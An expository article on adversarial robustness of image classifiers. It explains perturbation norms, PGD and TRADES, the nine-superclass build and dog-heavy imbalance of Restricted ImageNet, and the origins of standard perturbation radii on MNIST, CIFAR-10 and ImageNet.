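# Restricted ImageNet and small perturbation radii in tests of adversarial robustness

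## Adversarial perturbations, norms and robust accuracy

Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class subset of the ImageNet photographs that researchers use to test whether image classifiers resist adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen so that a classifier mislabels an image it had labelled correctly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) introduced the subset in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* because training a classifier to withstand such changes on the whole of ImageNet was too hard and took too much computation. They allowed much smaller changes on Restricted ImageNet than on the older datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the meaning of a Restricted ImageNet score depends a good deal on that choice.

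Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a neural network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the example that most introductions still use, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after each pixel value changes by about one grey level. Digital images usually store pixel values on an 8-bit scale from 0 to 255, and a grey level is one step on that scale. Researchers mostly rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which makes a grey level 1/255, or about 0.004.

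Tiny changes to an image can matter because they add up across many pixels. A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by εmn. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial images, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial images.

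The comparison also involves MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the dataset from which Restricted ImageNet is drawn. MNIST consists of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 consists of 32×32 colour images in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 3,072 numbers per image (three per pixel, for red, green and blue). ImageNet in its usual form contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually take them as 224×224 colour images, or 150,528 numbers each.

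### The ball of radius ε

A test of robustness must limit the attacker, who could otherwise replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. The limit is usually on the perturbation's norm, a single number that measures its size. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, and its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image x + δ for which the norm of δ is at most ε. This ε is the perturbation radius, which many papers call the perturbation budget.

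For an image of three grey pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.95), an ℓ∞ radius of 0.10 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.10, regardless of the changes to the others. The first pixel can therefore end up anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, and the ball is a cube. The perturbation (0.10, −0.10, 0.05) lies inside this cube, but its ℓ2 norm is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.15, which puts it outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.10. The ℓ2 norm limits the combined change across all pixels. The perturbations (0.10, 0, 0) and (0.06, −0.08, 0) both reach that limit, the first by changing one pixel and the second by changing two.

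The same ε therefore allows much larger changes under the ℓ∞ norm than under the ℓ2 norm, and the gap widens with the size of the image. For an image with n pixel values, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√n from its centre, which for MNIST is 28ε. The test also loses its point if ε is too large. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

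Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called this kind of limit "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defended it as precise enough to test. They also argued that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. However, a classifier that withstands attacks within the limit may still fail under realistic ones. Using the limit also means assuming that no change within the radius alters what the picture shows, and whether that is true depends on ε.

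### Worst-case loss and robust accuracy

Let f(x) be the class probabilities that a network assigns to image x, and let y be the correct label. A loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the prediction fits the label. Standard training, which uses unmodified images only, looks for network weights that make the average loss small:

standard loss = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. The worst-case loss lets an attacker act first:

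worst-case loss = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image. An attacker limited to one perturbation for all images would do less damage.

Benchmarks report accuracies rather than losses. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share for which it gives the correct label on every image in the ball. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls this quantity astuteness. Because the ball includes the unmodified image, true robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, and the two are equal at ε = 0. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as ε grows. A robust accuracy of 60% is hard to interpret without the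 norm and the radius.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Nobody can check every image in the ball. Even if each pixel value in an MNIST image could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations. Researchers instead search for an image that the network misclassifies, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps to increase the loss. In the usual test, the attacker knows the network's weights and can therefore compute gradients.

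Suppose the three-pixel image already has the perturbation δ = (0.08, −0.02, 0.04), the ℓ∞ radius is 0.10, and the step size α is 0.04. The next step goes as follows.

1. **Gradient.** The attacker runs the network on the current image, (0.28, 0.48, 0.99), and computes how the loss would change with each pixel value. Say the answer is (0.7, −0.002, 0.3).
2. **Signed step.** Only the signs count, (+1, −1, +1). Multiplied by α and added to δ, they give (0.12, −0.06, 0.08). The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 350 times smaller.
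3. **Projection.** The first entry now exceeds the radius, so the attacker cuts it back to the nearest permitted value: (0.10, −0.06, 0.08). Under the ℓ2 norm the whole vector would shrink to length ε instead, and the step would follow the gradient itself rather than its signs.
4. **Clipping.** The image is now (0.30, 0.44, 1.03). No pixel can be brighter than 1, so the third value drops to 1.00.

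In the notation of Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, steps 1 to 3 amount to

δ ← P( δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)) )

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image and P the projection. The attacker repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often from several random starting points in the ball. The number of steps and restarts belongs to the query budget, the amount of computation an attack may spend. It has nothing to do with the perturbation radius: the radius limits how far the image may move, and the query budget limits how hard the attacker may look.

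### Why a measured score is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the fraction of test images for which the model correctly classifies every image in the surrounding ball. An attack such as PGD tries only a few of those images. If it finds one that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust on that test image, but PGD can miss such an image. The score counts a test image as robust whenever the attack finds no misclassified image, so it can overestimate true robust accuracy but not underestimate it.

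Mądry and colleagues tested their own CIFAR-10 network against perturbations within an ℓ∞ radius of 8 grey levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unmodified images, 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The last three figures differ only in the attack used.

More steps do not always help. Doldo and colleagues observed that when PGD with a fixed step size fails on an image, it often ends up cycling through the same few points. A different starting point or a different kind of attack may still succeed. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, therefore recommended running several attacks and counting an image as misclassified if any of them fools the network. If two attacks each fool the network on a different 30% of the images, robust accuracy is 70% under either attack alone and 40% under both. AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks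 from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), applies this rule.

In practice, the bound is looser in some cases than in others. On ImageNet, according to Doldo and colleagues, plain PGD typically comes within 1% of the figure from an ensemble of attacks that needs much more computation. But a network's gradients can give the attacker no useful direction, which is called gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues warned that PGD may then fail even though the ball contains as many misclassified images as it would without masking.

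### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training tries to minimise the worst-case loss directly:

min over the weights of E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Mądry and colleagues treated this as two nested problems. For each batch of training images, PGD approximates the inner maximum using the network's current weights, and training then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. It isn't obvious that this should work, since the attack changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough step against the gradient at the exact inner maximum reduces the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth. Real networks don't quite meet these conditions, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum and the loss has kinks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

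Adversarial training with PGD takes much more computation than standard training. Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The steps must run in sequence because each one starts from the image the previous one produced. With K steps per batch plus the weight update, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts K + 1 forward and backward passes, compared with one for standard training. The exact multiple depends on the implementation, partly because a PGD step needs no gradient for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a multiple of 9 for the usual ten-step training on CIFAR-10. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), seven-step training of one CIFAR-10 network took about four days on a single graphics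 card. ImageNet has over a million images, each with 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

Adversarial training is still the standard against which researchers measure new defences. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) argue that this defence is effective, and that networks remain vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because of the computation it requires. That seems to overstate its effectiveness, since the best CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, on 300 million synthetic images, reached a robust accuracy of 74%.

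### TRADES and the weight β

The main alternative loss is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error, the share of images on which an attacker can succeed, into two parts: images that the network gets wrong without any attack, and images that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change flips the answer. TRADES has one term for each part:

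E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

D measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. Implementations generally use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The second term does not include the label y, so it penalizes changes in prediction within the ball whether or not the original prediction was correct. PGD again does the inner search, this time to maximize D. It has to start from a slightly perturbed image because at δ = 0 the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

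The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as 1/λ, sets the price of changing a prediction. At β = 0 only standard training remains. They measured the effect of raising it at ℓ∞ radii of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST, with these results in per cent:

| β | CIFAR-10, standard accuracy | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | MNIST, standard accuracy | MNIST, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 99.4 | 91.1 |
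| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 99.3 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the TRADES trade-off parameter from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by six percentage points and reduces standard accuracy by five. On MNIST, the same change barely reduces standard accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to MNIST being an easier task, but the perturbation radii also differ. Values of 5 or 6 have since become common on CIFAR-10. For example, *SORA* (2026), which is about faster adversarial training, uses 6 in all its TRADES experiments.

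A small β can also make measurements of robust accuracy less reliable. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports signs of gradient masking in all ten training runs at β = 1 on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. In these runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD was well above accuracy under an attack that uses no gradients. On CIFAR-10, one run in six showed the same signs.

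## How Restricted ImageNet is built and what its class balance does to scores

Tsipras and colleagues wanted to see how adversarial training affects standard accuracy as the training set grows, so they had to train many networks, using several perturbation radii and training set sizes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small enough for that. Training on all of ImageNet was too hard and took too much computation, so they kept only some of its animal classes and merged them into a few superclasses, broad labels that each cover several original classes.

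The computation needed to train robust classifiers on all of ImageNet is less of an obstacle now. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares 21 such classifiers, three of which were adversarially trained with three-step PGD for 300 epochs (passes through the training images).

### Nine superclasses from 203 classes

ImageNet's classes are numbered from 0 to 999, and related classes are mostly next to each other, so Tsipras and colleagues could define each superclass as a range of consecutive numbers. The first two columns below come from their paper. The others follow from these ranges and ImageNet's 50 test images per class.

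| Superclass | ImageNet classes (inclusive) | Original classes | Test images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 151–268 | 118 | 5,900 | 58.1% |
| Bird | 80–100 | 21 | 1,050 | 10.3% |
| Insect | 300–319 | 20 | 1,000 | 9.9% |
| Primate | 365–382 | 18 | 900 | 8.9% |
| Fish | 389–397 | 9 | 450 | 4.4% |
| Cat | 281–285 | 5 | 250 | 2.5% |
| Turtle | 33–37 | 5 | 250 | 2.5% |
| Crab | 118–121 | 4 | 200 | 2.0% |
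| Frog | 30–32 | 3 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Total | | 203 | 10,150 | 100% |

The total matches the 10,150 test images that Yang and colleagues reported. Their 257,748 training images also fit, at about 1,270 per original class.

Tsipras and colleagues wrote that they had formed eight superclasses, but their table lists nine. "Eight" is almost certainly a slip, since *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) and *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) both give nine, with the same ranges.

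The superclasses leave out some of the ImageNet classes that their names describe. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) counts 59 bird classes in ImageNet, but the "bird" superclass includes only 21 of them. The other 38 are not in the subset under any label, while nearly all the dog classes are included. Part of the imbalance comes from this choice of class ranges. With all 59 bird classes included, dogs would make up 49% of the test images instead of 58%.

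Tsipras and colleagues used existing training code to train a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network commonly used on ImageNet. They changed one setting, reducing the number of images per "epoch" (their quotation marks) from 1,280,000 to 76,800, which is only about 30% of the subset. If the number of epochs stayed the same, training went through 6% as many images as the full ImageNet recipe. The subset has about a fifth of ImageNet's images, so most of the further reduction came from showing the network each image less often.

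### A classifier that always answers "dog"

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "dog" is right on 5,900 of the 10,150 test images, a standard accuracy of 58.1%. No perturbation can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 58.1% at any radius and under either norm. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are the same size, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 10%.

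Robust accuracies on Restricted ImageNet thus have a high floor, and it helps to restate them as a share of the possible gain over it. For a robust accuracy a,

rescaled score = (a − 0.581) / (1 − 0.581)

Yang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 82.25% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet at the usual radius of 0.005. That is 24.1 points above the 58.1% floor, out of a possible 41.9, which gives a rescaled score of about 0.58. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 43.5% at a radius of 0.031, which rescales to 0.37 with the CIFAR-10 floor of 10%. The gap between the two datasets is 39 percentage points in raw accuracy but about 0.21 in rescaled score, and neither figure adjusts for the difference in radius.

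Some published robust accuracies are lower than the constant classifier's. In the same experiments, the network with standard training had a robust accuracy of 7.89%, and a network trained with locally linear regularization, which penalizes curvature in the loss around each image, had 52.62%. Both had standard accuracies above 93%, so they classify unattacked images much better than the constant classifier does. But 52.62% is weak evidence of moderate robustness, because a classifier that ignores the image can score higher.

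The rescaled score is also the lowest robust accuracy that the network can have on the animals that aren't dogs, given its overall accuracy. An overall accuracy of 82.25% corresponds to about 8,348 images. If the network withstood the attack on all 5,900 dogs, it did so on 2,448 of the 4,250 other images, or 58%. If it withstood the attack on all the other images, it did so on 69% of the dogs. The overall accuracy is compatible with both cases and anything in between.

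The small superclasses have little effect on total accuracy. Cats, turtles, crabs and frogs together make up 850 test images, or 8.4%. A network could get all of them wrong and still reach a standard accuracy of 91.6%, which is higher than the adversarially trained network's 90.33%. That network surely doesn't fail in this way, but its standard accuracy alone can't rule it out. Yang and colleagues noted that accuracy over all classes can hide failures on a rare one, and they proposed maintaining accuracy on each class as a stricter aim, but their tables give only the totals. Averaging the accuracies of the nine superclasses would be an easy remedy, since the constant classifier would then score 11%.

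The imbalance also affects training, because it lowers the loss of a network that ignores the image. If such a network always outputs the class frequencies, its average cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers) is about 1.45, with or without an attacker, compared with 2.20 if the nine classes were equally common. Adversarial training at a large radius can push a network towards this constant output, because the attacker can defeat any answer that depends on the image. This is hardly a danger at a radius of 0.005, as the 82.25% shows, but it could distort experiments at much larger radii.

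Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, are among the few users of the dataset who mention the imbalance. They studied whether people could tell photographs from images synthesized to match a network's internal features. The networks were trained on the unbalanced data, but Harrington and Deza considered the imbalance harmless for comparing a robust network with a standard one. They did balance the images they showed to people, drawing 100 photographs from each superclass, because people are better at telling dog images apart than fish images.

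### The MIT library and balanced versions

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) released *robustness*, a Python library for training and testing robust networks. It can load Restricted ImageNet from an ordinary copy of ImageNet, so most researchers don't need to assemble the subset by hand. The library's *robustness.datasets module* page gives the same nine ranges, with "monkey" in place of "primate". It lists no option for balancing the superclasses. A user can ask for a random subset of the training images, but it will have about the same proportion of dogs as the full set.

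The robustness library does offer balanced versions of other datasets. Its page *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* describes five ready-made groupings of ImageNet classes, with names such as living_9 and mixed_10. Users can load each grouping as it stands or with every superclass cut to the size of the smallest. The living_9 grouping is easy to confuse with Restricted ImageNet because both have nine superclasses of animals, but the superclasses are different. Those in living_9 include bovids, reptiles and arthropods, and they draw on whole branches of WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that ImageNet uses to organize its classes.

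The smallest superclass in Restricted ImageNet, frogs, has three original classes and 150 test images. Cutting every superclass to that size would leave 1,350 test images and discard 87% of the data. That may be why balanced versions are rare and why the existing ones also differ from the original in other ways.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, dropped the four smallest superclasses. They kept birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, with their original class ranges, and cut each to 10,000 images, so a constant answer scores 20%. Their ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a standard accuracy of 83%, compared with the 93.5% that Yang and colleagues got from standard training on all nine superclasses. The gap is smaller when each result is measured as a fraction of the distance from the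 constant-answer score to 100%, which gives 0.79 and 0.84.

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) reports a balanced version with all nine superclasses, 93,600 training images and 3,600 validation images. These counts don't fit the paper's class table, which is the usual one. A balanced set of that size needs 400 validation images per superclass, but the frog range supplies only 150, and the ranges for cats, turtles and crabs also fall short. The paper also says that the set covers 311 original classes, but the ranges in its table add up to 203. Rando and colleagues made the dataset with the MIT library, and the most likely explanation is that they loaded the balanced form of living_9. Its smallest superclass should be amphibians, which has eight ImageNet classes (three frogs and five salamanders and newts)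 and therefore exactly 400 validation images. If so, their results are for a different dataset from the one they named.

### What merging the labels does

A network that mistakes a beagle for a basset hound makes an error on ImageNet but not on Restricted ImageNet, where both breeds are labeled "dog". If a network that predicts the original classes is correct on every image in the perturbation ball, it also gives the correct superclass on all of them. The reverse doesn't hold, because its answer may change from one dog breed to another within the ball and still count as "dog". Merging labels can therefore raise the same network's standard accuracy and true robust accuracy but cannot lower them. An attacker who starts from a beagle must now make the network predict another superclass, such as "cat" or "bird", because the other 117 dog classes also count as correct.

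Experiments by Rando and colleagues give some idea of the size of the effect. They tested a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of small patches, with two different final layers. The rest of the network was the same in both cases, and neither version was adversarially trained.

| Final layer | Standard accuracy | PGD, radius 0.001 | PGD, radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
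| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 76.8% | 49.6% | 0.0% |
| Nine balanced superclasses | 97.5% | 89.2% | 0.0% |

At a radius of 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, robust accuracy is 40 points higher with the nine superclasses. At about eight grey levels, it is zero with either set of labels. The test images also differ, so not all of the 40-point gap is due to merging classes. But the comparison suggests that broad labels help most at very small radii, where many successful attacks may only change the prediction to a neighbouring class.

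In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues attacked 18 networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that smaller perturbations could generally fool the more accurate ones. They considered fine-grained labels as one possible explanation. A network that learns to separate dog breeds gains accuracy, but the sensitivity this requires may also let smaller perturbations change its answer. By that reasoning, networks should be easier to defend on a dataset that labels every breed "dog".

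They did not test the explanation directly, and one of their checks suggests that it is at most partial. They also aimed attacks at the label each network considered least likely. For one network, they measured how far these labels were from the correct ones in WordNet, and 96.6% were more than five steps away. Their stronger attacks still succeeded almost every time. So networks are also vulnerable to confusions between distant classes, which merging similar labels can't remove. The 7.89% robust accuracy of standard training on Restricted ImageNet also suggests this, since every failure there confuses one superclass with another.

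### Versions with scores that are not comparable

Papers that report robust accuracy on Restricted ImageNet can run quite different tests, and they differ most often in image size. Yang and colleagues shrank the photographs and cropped them to 64×64 pixels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also uses 64×64 images, with the same nine ranges but under the name "ImageNet-9". *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) keeps the 224×224 pixels usual for ImageNet. Tsipras and colleagues presumably do too, since they left the rest of their ImageNet code unchanged. The larger images have twelve times as many pixel values, and the same ε is not an equally hard test at both sizes.

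Training recipes vary too. In the 224×224 experiments of *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, half of each batch for adversarial training consisted of unmodified images, a mix that typically raises standard accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. The paper's own training method also uses images from outside the nine superclasses, taken from the ImageNet classes that the subset leaves out. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) starts from a ResNet-18 with standard training and adds only two epochs of adversarial training at a radius of 0.005. The test radius is 0.025, so the attacker may change each pixel value five times as much as in training. Yang and colleagues trained for 70 epochs and used 0.005 throughout.

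The pixel scale can also differ between papers. Laugros and colleagues gave their radii as 0.01 to 0.1 for pixel values from −1 to 1, which is 0.005 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also drew the radius at random for each image, so their robustness scores apply to a range of radii rather than a single radius.

Another variant needs no training on the subset. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) tests a classifier built from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and compares it with existing networks for all 1,000 classes. It scores each superclass for these networks by averaging the logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities, over the classes in that superclass. This rule can overturn a correct answer. Suppose a network given an image of a beagle assigns "beagle" a logit of 20, each of the other 117 dog classes a 2, and each of the five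 cat classes a 3. Its top class is "beagle", but the dog average is 254/118, or about 2.2, and the cat average is 3, so the image counts as a cat. Related breeds usually get high logits together, so such reversals may be rare. Adding up the probabilities within each superclass would avoid the error in this example.

For their own classifier, the authors used a different rule, in which the first class in each superclass represents the whole superclass. Chihuahua, class 151, therefore represents all dogs. It isn't obvious which rule gives higher scores, and the comparison between the new method and the older ones depends partly on that. The authors tested on only 256 random images because the attacks needed a lot of computation. A sample of that size would contain about 149 dogs and four frogs on average. At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error from sampling is 2.5 percentage points on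 256 images, compared with 0.4 on all 10,150. The radius was 4/255, about three times the usual one.

Other datasets with similar names merge ImageNet classes in much the same way. "Superclassing ImageNet", from *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), groups 253 original classes into ten superclasses. The largest contains 116 of those classes, so a classifier that always predicts it scores 46%. "Sub-ImageNet", from *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2019), uses ten original classes for each of its ten superclasses. This keeps it nearly balanced without discarding images from the larger groups, and lowers the score for always predicting one superclass to 10%.

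## The radii in use on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and where they came from

Most papers on adversarial robustness take their perturbation radii from earlier papers, and few explain the choice. The main reference today is RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It has no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet, but *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.0 as the standard ℓ2 radius for that dataset. The table lists the radii for pixel values from 0 to 1. The grey-level column is empty for ℓ2 radii because the ℓ2 norm does not limit each pixel value separately.

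| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Grey levels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues; Tsipras and colleagues |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 25.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.5 | | Tsipras and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues; Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 7.9 | Yang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 | Tsipras and colleagues |
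| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | | Croce and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | | Tsipras and colleagues |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 1.275 | Tsipras and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | | Tsipras and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 3.0 | | Scionis and colleagues |

### One grey level per pixel value

Multiplying an ℓ∞ radius by 255 gives the largest permitted change in grey levels. The MNIST radius of 0.3 allows an attacker to change a pixel value by 76.5 levels, almost a third of the way from black to white. The Restricted ImageNet radius of 0.005 allows a change of 1.275 levels. An 8-bit image file stores only whole levels, so an attacker who has to save the result can change each value by at most one level. Each value has three possible settings (one lower, unchanged or one higher), compared with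 17 at a radius of 8/255 and 153 at 0.3.

Having to use whole grey levels reduces the attacker's usable radius by 22% at 0.005 but by less than 1% at 0.3. Papers also commonly write 8/255 as 0.031, which is 7.9 grey levels, so a pixel in a saved image could change by at most seven levels instead of eight.

Robustness tests don't normally require pixel values to change by whole levels. The attack can add fractional amounts to the array of pixel values that goes into the network, so on Restricted ImageNet it can change each value by the full 1.275 levels. Since this gives the attacker more options, true robust accuracy in the usual test can't be higher than it would be against images saved in whole levels.

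A classifier could round its input to whole pixel levels itself. At a radius of 0.005, this would shrink the attacker's range from 1.275 levels to one, while at 8/255 it would change nothing. But Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench defences that rely on such rounding. Rounding makes the gradient zero, an extreme case of gradient masking.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10: 0.3 and 8/255

The first papers had no agreed radius. Goodfellow and colleagues mostly used 0.25 on MNIST in 2014. A year later Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at 0.7. This figure prompted Mądry and colleagues to remark that an attacker with a radius above 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Shaham and colleagues had tested only a single gradient step, which evidently did not produce the grey image.

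Mądry and colleagues set the two radii that most later work copied, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. They wrote that the permitted changes should capture "perceptual similarity", and they took the ℓ∞ ball as an established approximation to it, but they didn't explain how this aim led to 0.3 or 8. The MNIST radius is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the CIFAR-10 radius is on a scale from 0 to 255. On the first scale, 8 grey levels is about 0.031, so the MNIST radius is almost ten times as large. CIFAR-10 was still the harder test, with 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, compared with 89.3% on MNIST.

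On MNIST, 0.3 turned out to be close to the limit of their method. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that their released network had 93.7% accuracy under PGD at 0.3 and 0.02% at 0.4. Some loss is to be expected, since they had trained the network only for 0.3. But *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that adversarial training also failed at every larger radius tested, from 0.4 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.

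The 2017 paper called this understandable because such large changes are clearly visible. That explanation is incomplete, because although no method can succeed above 0.5, a digit changed by between 0.3 and 0.5 can be visibly distorted and still be readable. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues later trained MNIST networks at 0.4 with a different method, interval bound propagation, which calculates how far a network's outputs can move as the input varies within the ball. The failure at 0.4 was therefore at least partly a failure of PGD training, and 0.3 is not a natural boundary in the data.

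The smaller MNIST radius of 0.1 has a separate history. Wong and Kolter used it in 2017 for one of the first provable defences, which guarantee that no perturbation within the radius can change a prediction. Such guarantees are much harder to obtain than good results against a particular attack, and a small radius made them feasible. Zhang and colleagues then used 0.1 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10 in their experiments with the TRADES weight β. Yang and colleagues used the same two values a year later and described them as typical. Hongyang Zhang was an author of both papers, so the second probably took its values from the first.

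### Where 0.005 came from

Tsipras and colleagues included Mądry, who had co-written the 2017 paper with Tsipras. They kept the radius of 0.3 for MNIST but halved the CIFAR-10 radius to 4/255. For Restricted ImageNet, a new dataset, they chose 0.005. They listed these values in an appendix without explaining them, and said only that the right set of perturbations is in general "a domain specific question".

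The ℓ2 radius of 0.314 on CIFAR-10 is 80/255 to three decimal places, so it probably began as 80 on the 8-bit scale. The ℓ∞ radius of 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet is 1.275 on that scale, so it probably began as a round number on the scale from 0 to 1. Nothing suggests that anyone derived 0.005 from the size of the photographs or from a test of what people can see.

A second list in the same appendix shows how far below a visible change 0.005 is. To produce images that look like another class, Tsipras and colleagues ran attacks with much larger radii:

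| Dataset | ℓ∞, training and testing | ℓ∞, visible changes | ℓ2, training and testing | ℓ2, visible changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.125 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1 | 40 |

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the larger radius is 50 times the smaller one for Restricted ImageNet and 8 times for CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues wrote that the larger values can change an image's true class, which would make training against them impossible. But the ℓ∞ value for MNIST is 0.3 in both lists, and they did train at 0.3, so their remark can't be right for MNIST. This suggests that they adopted the MNIST radius without checking it against their own criterion.

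Later users of the subset had even less reason to reconsider the radius. Yang and colleagues needed a typical radius to compare with the distance between classes, and the paper that introduced the dataset had used 0.005. By then 0.005 was a convention, although its only basis was an unexplained table entry.

### ImageNet at 16/255

On the full ImageNet, radii first rose and then fell. The panda example of 2014 used a change of about one grey level, close to the Restricted ImageNet radius. Goodfellow and colleagues chose this size because it matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, and they wanted to show how small a change can fool an undefended network. Researchers who test a defence have an incentive to use larger radii, since surviving a large perturbation is more impressive.

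Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio raised the figure to 16 grey levels in 2016 and gave reasons for it. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, they compared attacks at a range of sizes and limited their further experiments to 16 levels or fewer, because changes of that size looked to them like slight noise at most but still made the network misclassify many images. The first reason rests on their own impression of the images, and the second is a matter of convenience.

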